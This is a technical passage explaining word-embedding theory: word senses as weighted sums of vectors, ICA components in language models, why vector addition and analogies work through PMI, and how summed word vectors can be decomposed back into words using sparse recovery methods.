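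Making axes more interpretable can also lose other information. With SPINE, the correlation between cosine similarity and human judgments of word similarity fell from .668 to .648 for GloVe and from .684 to .628 for word2vec. When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 or more units, the axes became more coherent but performance on other tasks dropped severely. In the extreme case, where every axis stands for a single word, the axes would be perfectly interpretable, but "good" would be no closer to "excellent" than to "gravel", as in the earlier example.

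### Several senses in one vector

The axes for "remote" suggest that a single static vector can contain several meanings of a word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, give a precise account of how. Suppose someone labelled every occurrence of "tie" in a corpus by its sense, such as the item of clothing (tie₁) or the drawn match (tie₂), and trained a separate vector for each. Arora and colleagues claim that the ordinary vector is close to a weighted sum of these:

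v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie₁ + α₂v_tie₂ + …

Each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. If "tie" referred to clothing in 60% of its occurrences in the corpus and to a drawn match in 40%, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

The argument assumes a simple model of text in which a "discourse vector" c represents the topic at each point, and a word w with vector v_w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). Arora and colleagues show that under this model one can approximate a word's vector by averaging the word vectors in each window of text around the word, averaging the results over all windows, and multiplying by a matrix that is the same for every word. If 60% of the windows are about clothing, the overall average is 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the average of the rest. Multiplying by a matrix preserves such sums, so the word's vector is approximately a sum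 of its sense vectors with the same weights.

They tested this by creating artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both members of each pair with a single new token throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for the token. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine between the trained GloVe vector and the predicted weighted sum averaged 0.91. It was still 0.77 when the new tokens had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. For real ambiguous words, they estimated each sense's vector from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the cosine for a word with three senses would be only about 0.1, but real word vectors share common directions, so the fair baseline is higher.

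The vector v_tie alone doesn't reveal the senses of "tie", because it has infinitely many decompositions. Arora and colleagues therefore split all words at once using a shared dictionary, since the clothing sense of "tie" should have something in common with "jacket" and "shoe". They used sparse coding with about 2,000 dictionary vectors, which they call discourse atoms, and allowed each word at most five. They arrived at 2,000 by running the algorithm repeatedly from different random starting points. Many of the same atoms kept reappearing, and merging the duplicates from two runs gave a set of about the same size.

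For "tie", the algorithm found these five atoms:

| Words nearest to the atom | Plausible sense of "tie" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | item of clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports match |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | something that fastens |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | none |

Two of the atoms cover nearly the same sense, and the last is a mistake. Arora and colleagues report that the last atom or two are often wrong. Allowing more than five atoms mostly added noise, because the amounts of the extra atoms were too small to distinguish from noise. Rare senses are hard to detect for the same reason. If a word has two senses with perpendicular vectors of equal length, and one sense accounts for only 5% of the word's uses, the cosine between the word's vector and that sense's vector is about 0.05.

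To compare the method with people, they designed a "police lineup" for 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total. The task was to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20, the rest of which belonged to other words. Each sense appeared as eight related words, such as "navigate, nocturnal, mouse, wing, cave, sonic, fly, dark" for the animal sense of "bat". When the algorithm chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would have achieved about 18% and 20%. The human participants were graduate students in science and engineering, and the algorithm performed about as well as the non-native English speakers among them.

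This is good evidence that static word vectors contain information about several senses, but weaker evidence that the atoms are the senses. English has far more word senses than the 2,000 atoms, which were too coarse for the task, so the algorithm's scores also used the similarity between each candidate sense and the whole word vector.

### Independent components in current models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) later applied ICA to the contextual vectors inside language models, using a million vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The standard algorithm stops only when every component has converged, which happened for just 2 of 12 layers on GPT-2's raw vectors. Scaling each vector to length 1 and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised the number of layers to 10.

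Liu and Han then checked the components more thoroughly than word intrusion does. Annotators looked at high-scoring examples and, when the pattern was unclear, middling and near-zero ones. They proposed a label and wrote sentences that should and shouldn't activate the component. For a component labelled as scientific citations, a reference to the paper "Attention is all you need" scored −16.0 (the sign is arbitrary in ICA), while an ordinary sentence about the same paper scored 0.1. Annotators found usable labels for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 of them with high confidence.

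Many of these components were tied to a particular word or short phrase. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needed to respond, and found that the less Gaussian components generally needed less text (rank correlations between −.41 and −.50). They suggest that such components are easier to label because the trigger is visible in the examples. If so, the criterion ICA maximizes also favors features that are easy to name, and a high share of labelled components doesn't mean ICA has found most of what the model represents.

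There is less evidence for models that produce one vector per text. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applies ICA to output embeddings but notes that ICA is classically applied to continuous signals such as images, whose structure embeddings lack. ICA also needs at least as many texts as components, and partly for that reason the study fitted only a few components. ICA's axes also may not be the only sensible units. *SCDTour* (2025), a method for detecting changes in word meaning, sorts ICA axes and merges them into fewer, broader ones. The merged axes remained interpretable and worked about as well as before for detecting changes.

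### Deleting half the coordinates

The output coordinates of current text embedding models differ from the axes that ICA finds. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted a random half of the coordinates in six encoders' embeddings and tested the rest on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The table gives the share of original performance retained, averaged over ten random deletions.

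| Encoder | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| E5-large | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9% | 97.8% |

When random halves of the coordinates were deleted, task results varied little from one deletion to the next. If each feature had its own coordinate, a deletion would remove any given feature about half the time, and results on a task that depended on that feature would vary widely. The small variation is consistent with each useful feature being a direction that mixes many coordinates. A random half of the coordinates keeps about half of such a direction's squared length, which is often enough to read the feature. Some coordinates could still have meanings, since several could carry the same information. But the result does mean that looking up the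 top texts for one coordinate is unlikely to reveal something the embedding depends on.

Takeshita and colleagues explain the small losses differently. When they removed one coordinate at a time, performance often improved slightly. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates lowered the average classification score, so a random deletion removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. But the individual effects were tiny, with the score staying between about 0.714 and 0.715 whichever coordinate they removed. It is also unclear how many coordinates are harmful in general. More than 20% of MPNet's coordinates lowered performance on five of 13 retrieval datasets, but about 16% would hurt exactly five if each coordinate helped or hurt each dataset at random.

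Deleting more coordinates eventually hurts performance. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), E5-large lost about 13 points in classification when only 128 of its coordinates remained. Text generation can be even more sensitive. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half the coordinates of the final vectors that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose each next word, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76% to about 1%. Half the coordinates may be enough to tell whether two texts are about the same thing, but one wrong word can make a long calculation fail.

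## Why can word vectors be added and subtracted at all?

Several of the methods above depend on adding or subtracting word vectors. Semantic projection subtracts "small" from "large", and the account of ambiguous words treats the vector of "tie" as a weighted sum of sense vectors. But word2vec's training never involves such sums, because its classifier deals with one word and one neighbour at a time. Addition works, to the extent that it does, because training makes the dot products of word and neighbour vectors approximate the logarithms of certain probability ratios. Adding word vectors adds these logarithms, which multiplies the ratios.

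### What the dot products measure

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

Here p(c) is the share of all context-window positions that the word c fills, and p(c | w) is its share of the positions around w. If c fills 1% of all positions but 5% of those around w, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.61. The PMI is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

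In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec's dot products approximate PMI. For each real neighbour, training draws k random words, and the classifier estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = v_w · u_c. Suppose the pair (w, c) occurs n times in the corpus and would occur n₀ times by chance. The random draws then produce about k n₀ fake copies of the pair, so training tries to maximize

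n log σ(x) + k n₀ log σ(−x).

The derivative is zero when n σ(−x) = k n₀ σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best value of x satisfies eˣ = n/(k n₀), and therefore

v_w · u_c = log(n/n₀) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

This result assumes that training can set each dot product independently of the others, which takes far more coordinates than word2vec vectors normally have. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors for 189,533 words and measured how far the training objective was from its best possible value. With k = 5, it was off by 39% for vectors of 100 coordinates, 36% for 500 and 7% for 1,000. With too few coordinates, training gives up some accuracy on rare pairs to fit frequent ones better, because frequent pairs contribute more to the objective.

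### Adding vectors multiplies ratios

If we ignore the constant log k for now, the dot product of a sum is

(v_a + v_b) · u_c = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) = log [p(c | a)/p(c) × p(c | b)/p(c)].

Suppose a context word c has a probability of 0.01 overall, 0.05 near the word a, and 0.04 near the word b. The ratios to the overall probability are 5 and 4, and their product is 20. The sum of the vectors for a and b therefore predicts that c has a probability of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 when both words are nearby.

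In this sense a sum acts like "and". A context word scores highest if it fits both words, and a poor fit with one can cancel a good fit with the other. For instance, ratios of 5 and 0.2 multiply to 1, which is no better than chance. This helps explain why "Russian" plus "river" was near "Volga River" in the earlier example. Averaging the vectors instead takes the square root of the product, about 4.5 in the example with ratios 5 and 4. This weakens the preferences but keeps the context words in the same order.

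Whether 0.2 is the right probability depends on how a and b are related. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | a, b) = p(c) × p(a, b | c) / p(a, b).

If a and b are independent overall, and also independent given c, both joint probabilities split into products. The right-hand side then becomes p(c) times the two ratios, exactly as the sum predicts. For the general case, Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the correction that the sum needs:

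Δ_c = log [p(a, b | c) / (p(a | c) p(b | c))] − log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The first term measures how strongly a and b are associated near c, and the second how strongly they are associated in general. The correction is also zero when the two terms are equal, so two associated words cause no error as long as the context word doesn't make their association stronger or weaker.

Near-synonyms violate this condition. In the extreme case, b is the same word as a, so it adds no information and the probability of c should stay at 0.05. But adding the vectors squares the ratio of 5, which gives a prediction of 0.25. Cosine similarity hides this error because it ignores vector length. For set phrases, the predicted probability can be too low. "Hot" and "dog" occur together much more often than by chance, and the association is probably even stronger near "mustard". If it were twice as strong there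 as in general, the sum would give "mustard" half the probability it should have.

### When a sum lands on another word

Claims about addition often compare a sum with the vector of a third word, as when "man" plus "royal" comes close to "king". Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, worked out the error in such comparisons. For this example, their result is

PMI(king, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) + ρ_c + σ_c − τ.

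The last two terms are the dependence errors, the two parts of Δ_c above, with τ the same for every context word. The new term is the paraphrase error,

ρ_c = log [p(c | king) / p(c | man, royal)],

which is small if "king" has the same neighbours as "man" and "royal" have when they occur together. If all the errors are small, the sum will be close to "king".

But a sum can be close to a word's vector without having the same typical neighbours. This could happen if large errors cancelled each other, although Allen and Hospedales consider that very unlikely across thousands of context words. A more realistic cause is compression, because reducing the long lists of PMI values to a few hundred coordinates can hide a difference between the sum and the word. The proof also assumes that compression roughly preserves sums, which Allen and Hospedales did not prove for word2vec.

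The constant log k adds a further error. A single word2vec vector contributes −log k to each dot product, but a sum of two vectors contributes it twice. With k = 5, the sum's implied ratios are all too small by a factor of 5. The constant cancels in a difference between two vectors, such as king − man, so this error should affect analogies less than plain sums.

### The effect of word frequency

The original form of skip-gram, which sums over the whole vocabulary instead of drawing random words, has a different problem. Its dot products approximate log p(c | w), plus a constant for each word w, so they also reflect how common c is, and adding two vectors counts this frequency twice.

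Comparing the context word c from the example with a rarer word d shows the effect. The word d has a base rate of 0.0001 and a probability of 0.002 near a and 0.002 near b. Both of its ratios are 20, so its probability near both words should be 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04. The corresponding probability for c is 0.2, five times as high. But adding the original skip-gram vectors multiplies the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 for c and 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004 for d. This makes c 500 times as likely as d.

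Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, proved that addition is exact for this form of skip-gram if all words are equally frequent and the words around any given word occur independently of one another. They call equal frequencies unrealistic because real frequencies are much closer to Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. When frequencies are unequal, finding the correct combined vector means solving a system of nonlinear equations instead of adding. They also cite earlier experiments in which addition worked better after researchers made word frequencies in the training text more even.

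PMI already divides by the base rate, so vectors that approximate it do not require equal word frequencies. Drawing random words instead of computing the full sum therefore also makes the vectors better suited to addition.

### Two-word phrases

A phrase can have a vector of its own if we treat it as a single token and record the words around it. Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, studied how far this vector can be from the average of the two words' vectors. They start from the fact that every occurrence of "tax rate" is also an occurrence of "rate". The contexts of "rate" are therefore a mixture of those of "tax rate" and those of "rate" elsewhere. For suitable vectors, this gives

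v_rate ≈ (1 − π₁) v_tax rate + π₁ v_rate elsewhere,

where π₁ is the share of occurrences of "rate" that are not next to "tax". The decomposition of "tie" into senses used the same kind of mixture. "Tax" has a similar equation with its own share, π₂. Averaging the two vectors reinforces the phrase's vector, which both contain, while the parts from elsewhere are largely unrelated and partly cancel.

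For a very large corpus, with vectors scaled to a length of about 1, Tian and colleagues proved that

distance ≤ √[½(π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂)].

The table shows what this means when both words have the same share.

| Share of each word's uses next to the other | Maximum distance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 1.21 |

For comparison, if the phrase's vector and the two word vectors were all at right angles to one another, the distance would be 1.22. The guarantee is therefore strongest for names like "Hong Kong", whose parts rarely occur separately, so there is little to compose, and it ensures almost nothing for an ordinary phrase such as "green bicycle". The actual distance could be much smaller than the upper bound, but Tian and colleagues describe the bound as remarkably tight in experiments on a real corpus.

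The proof also applies only when the vectors represent probabilities through a function of the form xᵏ/k with k below 0.5, or through the logarithm, which is the limiting case k = 0. This k is unrelated to the number of random words. Such functions rise steeply near zero and then flatten out, which keeps a few very large values from dominating the vector. The proof does not cover raw probabilities, where k = 1.

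### Correcting a sum with a linear map

Directions that all word vectors share, such as the offset in the first section, can distort a sum even when its words fit together well. Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018), in *A La Carte Embedding*, correct for this with the same kind of matrix as in the account of word senses, which turns the average vector of a word's neighbors in text into the word's own vector. They estimate the matrix from known words by linear regression, and it can then turn a sum of vectors into a vector for a new word.

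One of their tests used the definitions of 300 words. Each method had to reconstruct a word's vector from the words in its definition, and the score was how high the true vector ranked among the result's nearest neighbours in a vocabulary of 259,376 words.

| Method | Median rank of the true vector |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 3,381 |
| Addition without very common words | 861 |
| Addition followed by the learned matrix | 165.5 |

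Plain addition did far better than chance, which would give a median rank of about 130,000. The matrix improved the rank about twentyfold. Since multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, the corrected result is still a sum with one vector per word. So some of plain addition's errors come from the vectors being added, not from addition itself. But with a median rank of 165, more than a hundred other words typically still fit the definition better than the right one.

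### Why differences between words line up

As Lee summarizes it, the usual explanation of why king − man + woman lands near "queen" is that for most context words c,

p(c | man) / p(c | woman) ≈ p(c | king) / p(c | queen).

Both ratios are close to 1 for context words such as "sleep" and "food", but not for words such as "he", "she" and "dress". Taking logarithms gives

PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c) ≈ PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c).

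If this holds for every context word, the two differences are equal and the four words form a parallelogram. But this explanation assumes the pattern in the ratios, and it doesn't explain why the parallelogram remains when training compresses the PMI values into a few hundred coordinates.

Allen and Hospedales explain the pattern through paraphrases. Rearranging the analogy gives king + woman ≈ queen + man, so they argue that "king" and "woman" together should have the same typical neighbours as "queen" and "man" together. Both sides have dependence errors, which may partly cancel. These errors can't cancel in the same way when a sum is compared with a single word.

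Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia text. Only 16% of the word pairs it requires, such as "king" and "woman", occurred in the same five-word window. For these, they measured the paraphrase error between the two sides of each analogy and ranked it against the errors for 100 million other word pairs. If the explanation were right, the correct pair would have had one of the smallest errors, but its average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of relation. The dependence errors didn't cancel well either, and were three to nine times as large as the paraphrase errors.

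Some of this is probably noise, because we can't reliably estimate which neighbours two words typically have together if they share only a handful of windows in a small corpus. But word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window size, performed about as well on analogies as one would expect, so it can apparently place "king" and "woman" correctly without many joint occurrences of the two.

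### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a theory that doesn't require such joint occurrences. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assume that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently. The ratio p(i, j)/(p(i) p(j)) for two words i and j is then a product with one factor per attribute, and each factor depends only on which of the two words have that attribute.

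Suppose a royal word's ratio with "throne" is eight times that of a non-royal word with otherwise the same attributes. The PMI of "king" with "throne" is then log 8 higher than that of "man", and the PMI of "queen" is log 8 higher than that of "woman". This difference may vary between context words, but for each context word it is the same for both pairs. The four word vectors therefore form an exact parallelogram.

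The theory also explains why a few hundred coordinates can be enough. After taking logarithms, the product becomes a sum over attributes:

log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] = Σ_k [δ_k + η_k (α_i,k + α_j,k) + γ_k α_i,k α_j,k].

Here α_i,k is +1 if word i has attribute k and −1 if it doesn't, and the other letters are constants for each attribute. If there are d attributes, vectors with d + 1 coordinates can reproduce the whole PMI table, however many words it contains. The attributes contribute to the coordinates only by addition, so changing one attribute moves every word's vector by the same amount.

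If we compress the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms, this is no longer guaranteed. Combinations of attributes, such as being both royal and female, then get their own directions. Analogies are nearly exact only if the attributes all have weak effects of about equal strength and the vectors have no more than d + 1 coordinates. Korchinski and colleagues tested this prediction on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Vectors based on logarithms solved more analogies than those based on raw ratios, and their accuracy leveled off as the number of coordinates grew.

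The theory also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers remove the direct co-occurrences of pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" from the data. Each word's position depends on its ratios with all context words, so a few missing values have little effect. This may also be why word2vec did well on Fournier and Dunbar's small corpus.

In real text, the directions of the PMI table vary widely in importance. Korchinski and colleagues therefore prefer their theory to an earlier one, which assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. That assumption would make many of the table's directions equally important.

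Real vocabularies are much less regular than the theory assumes. English has no word for most combinations of attributes, and "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since a queen may be a ruler or a ruler's wife. In simulations, the parallelograms persisted despite random noise and the removal of most of the possible words, but this doesn't show that most English words can be described by a short list of independent attributes. The theory also covers only the relation between a word and its attributes. Even if the vector for "queen" is the sum of a royal part and a female part, the vector for "tax rate" need not be the sum of the vectors for "tax" and "rate".

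### What analogy tests measure

The best-known analogy test, from the 2013 paper that introduced skip-gram, has 19,544 questions, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to ...?" About half test grammar and the rest test meaning. Levy and Goldberg used it and a second test, which has only grammatical questions such as "good is to best as smart is to ...?", to compare word2vec with two methods that work directly on the PMI table. The first method takes a word's row of PMI values, subtracts log k from each, sets negative results to zero, and uses the resulting row as the word's vector. The second compresses these rows to 1,000 coordinates with a singular value decomposition. The table gives each method's best result over three values of k.

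| Method | Correlation with human similarity ratings | Mixed analogies solved | Grammatical analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| PMI rows | .721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| Compressed PMI rows | .735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |

On the mixed questions, the PMI rows did slightly better than word2vec, which is good evidence that the analogies come from the co-occurrence counts and don't require a trained classifier. Levy and Goldberg suggest that word2vec did better on grammatical questions because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, and those questions depend on very common words such as "the" and "will". Their results also show that one method can be better than another at judging similarity but worse at solving analogies.

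These scores don't directly measure whether the differences between words are parallel, for two reasons. One is the scoring rule, which picks the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, king) × cos(x, woman) / cos(x, man),

instead of the word closest to king − man + woman. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The other is that the search excludes the three words in the question. Most tests that use plain addition and subtraction exclude them too, and this can make a large difference.

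Suppose all word vectors have length 1, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.8, and the difference woman − man is at right angles to "king". Then king − man + woman has a cosine of 1/√1.4, or about 0.85, with "king". Unless "queen" is even closer, the nearest word is "king". Once "king" is excluded, "queen" can be the top result just because it is one of the nearest neighbours of "king". Similarly, "rats" could be the top result for "hand is to hands as rat is to ...?" whatever difference we add, since it is probably very close to "rat".

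Fournier and Dunbar review several earlier criticisms of the test and say that it mixes three properties: whether the differences between paired words are parallel, whether the two words in each pair are close together, and whether groups such as royal titles and ordinary words for people occupy separate regions of the space. They report that parallel differences contribute only a little to high scores. They also note that accuracy varies greatly between types of relation, so an average over the whole test can hide relations for which the arithmetic hardly works.

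A more direct test skips the search and measures the angles between differences. If the vectors encode the past tense as a direction, jumped − jump should be more parallel to walked − walk than to a difference between mismatched words. According to Fournier and Dunbar, earlier work using this test found more parallelism than chance would produce, but the parallelism was weak, and differences for the same relation were generally closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

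Averaging can recover a feature axis even when the difference vectors for a relation are only weakly parallel. Suppose the differences all have the same length, any two have a cosine of 0.2, and they share only one direction. Each difference then has a cosine of only about 0.45 with that direction, but the average of 25 differences has a cosine of about 0.93. Semantic projection therefore averages the differences from several pairs of opposites to build an axis, whereas an analogy question uses only a single pair.

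## If many word vectors are added, can the words be recovered?

Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018) showed in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* that one can often work out exactly which words went into a sum of word vectors, and with what weights, if the words come from a known dictionary and there aren't too many of them. A sum has no more coordinates than each of its terms, and in the two-dimensional plane from the earlier examples, adding vectors often loses the individual words. But vectors with hundreds of coordinates leave much more room to tell different sums apart.

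A 300-dimensional vector has enough space to record which 36 words were added, but recovering them from the sum is harder. Picking 36 words from a dictionary of 100,000 takes about 460 bits of information, and 300 coordinates stored at 32 bits each hold 9,600 bits.

### Comparing the sum with each word

The simplest method takes the dot product of the sum with every word's vector in the dictionary and picks the words with the highest scores. Summers-Stay and colleagues describe a refinement proposed by Pentti Kanerva, who works on computing with very long random vectors. A sum of such vectors is similar to each of its members, so it can represent them as a set. To list the members, one finds the vector nearest to the sum, subtracts it, and searches again with the remainder. Kanerva noted that this works only for small sets.

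For random vectors, we can estimate how small. Suppose s is the sum of m vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in d dimensions. If v is one of them, then v · s is 1 plus the dot products of v with the other m − 1 vectors. If v is not in the sum, v · s consists only of accidental dot products with the m members. Each of these has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so their total, the interference, has a standard deviation of √(m/d). The largest of N such totals typically lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. With a dictionary of N words, the best false match therefore scores about

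√(2 ln N) × √(m/d).

This reaches 1, the average score of a true member, when m = d/(2 ln N). For d = 300 and N = 100,000, that is 300/23, or about 13 words.

Finding every word in a single pass fails with even fewer words, because interference also pushes the scores of some words in the sum below 1. With eight words, the lowest score for a word in the sum and the highest for a word outside it are both about 0.78. Kanerva's method works with more words, since each step only requires the highest score for a word in the sum to exceed the highest for a word outside it. With 20 words, these scores are about 1.47 and 1.24. But subtracting a wrong word leaves an error in all later steps. Longer vectors also help. Kanerva typically used 10,000 coordinates, for which the formula gives about 430 words instead of 13.

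Recovery fails much sooner with real word vectors. Summers-Stay and colleagues averaged 300-dimensional word vectors and searched a dictionary of 100,000 words for the average's nearest neighbors, but they recovered only two words.

One reason is that similar words reinforce each other's scores. Suppose a sum contains five fruits whose vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, and the word "fruit" has a cosine of 0.65 with each of them. Each of the five scores 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, but "fruit" scores 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 without being in the sum. Summers-Stay and colleagues found that the nearest word to the average of 90 fruits was "fruit". Another reason is that real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, which makes accidental overlaps larger. If real vectors overlapped as much as random vectors do in 100 dimensions, the limit of 13 words would fall to about four.

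### Solving for all the words at once

Matching scores each word separately, so it can't take into account that "fruit" scores high only because of "apple" and "pear". A regression can, because it looks for the weights of all words together. If W is a matrix with the word vectors as its columns and x is the list of their weights, the task is to solve

s = W x.

With 300 coordinates and 100,000 words, recovering the words means solving 300 equations for 100,000 unknown weights, one per word. These equations have infinitely many solutions. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because only a few words went into the sum and so nearly all the weights are zero.

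To see why this helps, suppose two different combinations of at most k words gave the same sum. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k word vectors that equals zero. This is impossible if any 2k vectors in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In 300 dimensions, any 300 or fewer random vectors are linearly independent. A sum of 150 words therefore has only one solution that uses 150 words or fewer.

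Finding that solution by trial and error is impractical because there are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose even 10 words from 100,000. In *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, White, Togneri and colleagues (2016) proved that choosing the best selection of vectors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof shows that such a method could also be used to decide whether some of the integers in a given set add up to zero, which is a well-known hard problem.

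White and colleagues used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step, to turn a sentence's summed vector back into its bag of words (a list of the words and how often each occurs). They demonstrated this on a large corpus and believed they were the first to do so. But *An Autoencoder Approach to Learning Bilingual Word Representations* (2014) had already trained a network to predict a sentence's words from the sum of their vectors, after passing that sum through a nonlinear function. That problem is easier because training could adjust the word vectors to suit the task.

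Another way around the difficulty is to minimize the total absolute weight instead of the number of words. This method, basis pursuit, solves

minimize Σ |xᵢ| subject to W x = s.

Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh (2019) explain in *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* that standard linear programming methods can solve the basis pursuit problem, and that under suitable conditions its solution is also the sparsest one. Like the penalty in sparse coding, minimizing the total weight favors using few vectors. For example, suppose the vectors are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71), and the sum is just c. Using c has a total weight of 1, while 0.71a + 0.71b gives the same vector with a total weight of 1.41, so basis pursuit gives c alone. Minimizing the sum of the squared weights instead would use all three vectors, with weights of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5.

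LASSO, a widely used regression method, doesn't insist on an exact fit. Like sparse coding, it balances the residual against the total weight, but here the dictionary is already known. It minimizes

½ |s − W x|² + λ Σ |xᵢ|.

LASSO drops words that belong to the sum if λ is too high and includes words that don't if λ is too low. It also shrinks the weights of the words it keeps. For a sum that consists of one word with a weight of 1, it returns a weight of 1 − λ.

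### Narrowing the candidates

Summers-Stay and colleagues run through all values of λ from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one. They do this with Dual Polytope Projection, a screening method that quickly rules out words whose weight would be zero. They collect every word that gets a nonzero weight at any λ, then keep as many of the highest-weighted words as the vectors have coordinates. With 300 coordinates, this gives 300 equations in 300 unknown weights, which have exactly one solution if the candidates' vectors are linearly independent.

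If all the words in the sum are among the candidates, this solution gives them their true weights and the other candidates zero. The screening can therefore include wrong words, as long as it keeps all the right ones. For a sum of 36 words, 264 of the 300 candidates can be wrong.

The table shows how many words each method recovered from an average of 300-dimensional vectors with a dictionary of 100,000 words.

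| Method | Words recovered |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2 |
| LASSO with λ = 0.02 | 5 |
| Screening, then an exact solution | 36 |

Since the screening also uses LASSO, the difference between the last two rows comes from trying many values of λ and from the exact solution at the end. The comparison doesn't show how well LASSO would do with the best single λ.

Recovery fails fairly suddenly as more words are added. Summers-Stay and colleagues used a theory of random vectors to calculate how many words from a dictionary of 10,000 should be recoverable in most cases. Their experiments with real word vectors matched these numbers reasonably well. The table compares the calculated numbers with the estimate for simple matching, d/(2 ln N).

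| Coordinates | Matching random vectors | Solving for all words at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 11 |
| 300 | 16 | 41 |
| 600 | 33 | 97 |

Solving for all words at once works better than matching, even with random vectors, because it accounts for the overlaps between word vectors, which matching treats as noise. The right-hand column applies to most sets of words, but some sets are harder to recover. The same theory guarantees recovery of every set only below 3, 11 and 25 words, respectively.

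The size of the dictionary matters less than the number of words in the sum. Mousavi and colleagues give a sufficient number of random measurements, which here means coordinates, as

d ≥ C k ln(eN/k),

where k is the number of words in the sum, e is about 2.72, and C is a constant that depends on how strict a guarantee one wants. Doubling the number of words nearly doubles the coordinates needed, but doubling the dictionary adds only a little.

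Summers-Stay and colleagues added up the vectors of all 90 fruits on Wikipedia's list. They could recover the whole list, and even a separate weight for each fruit, from a single 600-dimensional vector.

### Why related words are easier to recover

The fruits may have been easier to recover because they are related. In a test with a dictionary of 538,116 words, Summers-Stay and colleagues recovered around 20 words when they chose the words at random. They then picked one word at random and added up a random half of its nearest neighbors. From these sums, they recovered more than 90 words with vectors of the same length.

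This seems to contradict the fruit example, where similarity caused false matches. It also goes against the usual theory of compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from a small number of measurements. One of its guarantees, which Mousavi and colleagues review, depends on μ, the highest cosine (ignoring the sign) between any two vectors in the dictionary. Basis pursuit is certain to work if the number of words is less than

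½ (1 + 1/μ).

If the dictionary contains two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.9, this bound is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only a single word. The guarantee is very cautious, though. Even for 100,000 random vectors in 300 dimensions, where the highest cosine would be about 0.39, it would cover only one word.

In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) added up the word vectors of film reviews and of single sentences from reviews, then used basis pursuit to recover the words. Trained vectors needed only half as many coordinates as random vectors for almost perfect recovery. But when the researchers replaced the real texts with randomly chosen words, the trained vectors did worse than the random ones, so the advantage of trained vectors depends on the words belonging together.

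Their explanation uses the fact that word counts can't be negative. Suppose there is a vector h whose dot product is exactly 1 with every word in the sum and less than 1 with every other word in the dictionary. For any list of weights that adds up to s,

h · s = Σ xᵢ (h · vᵢ).

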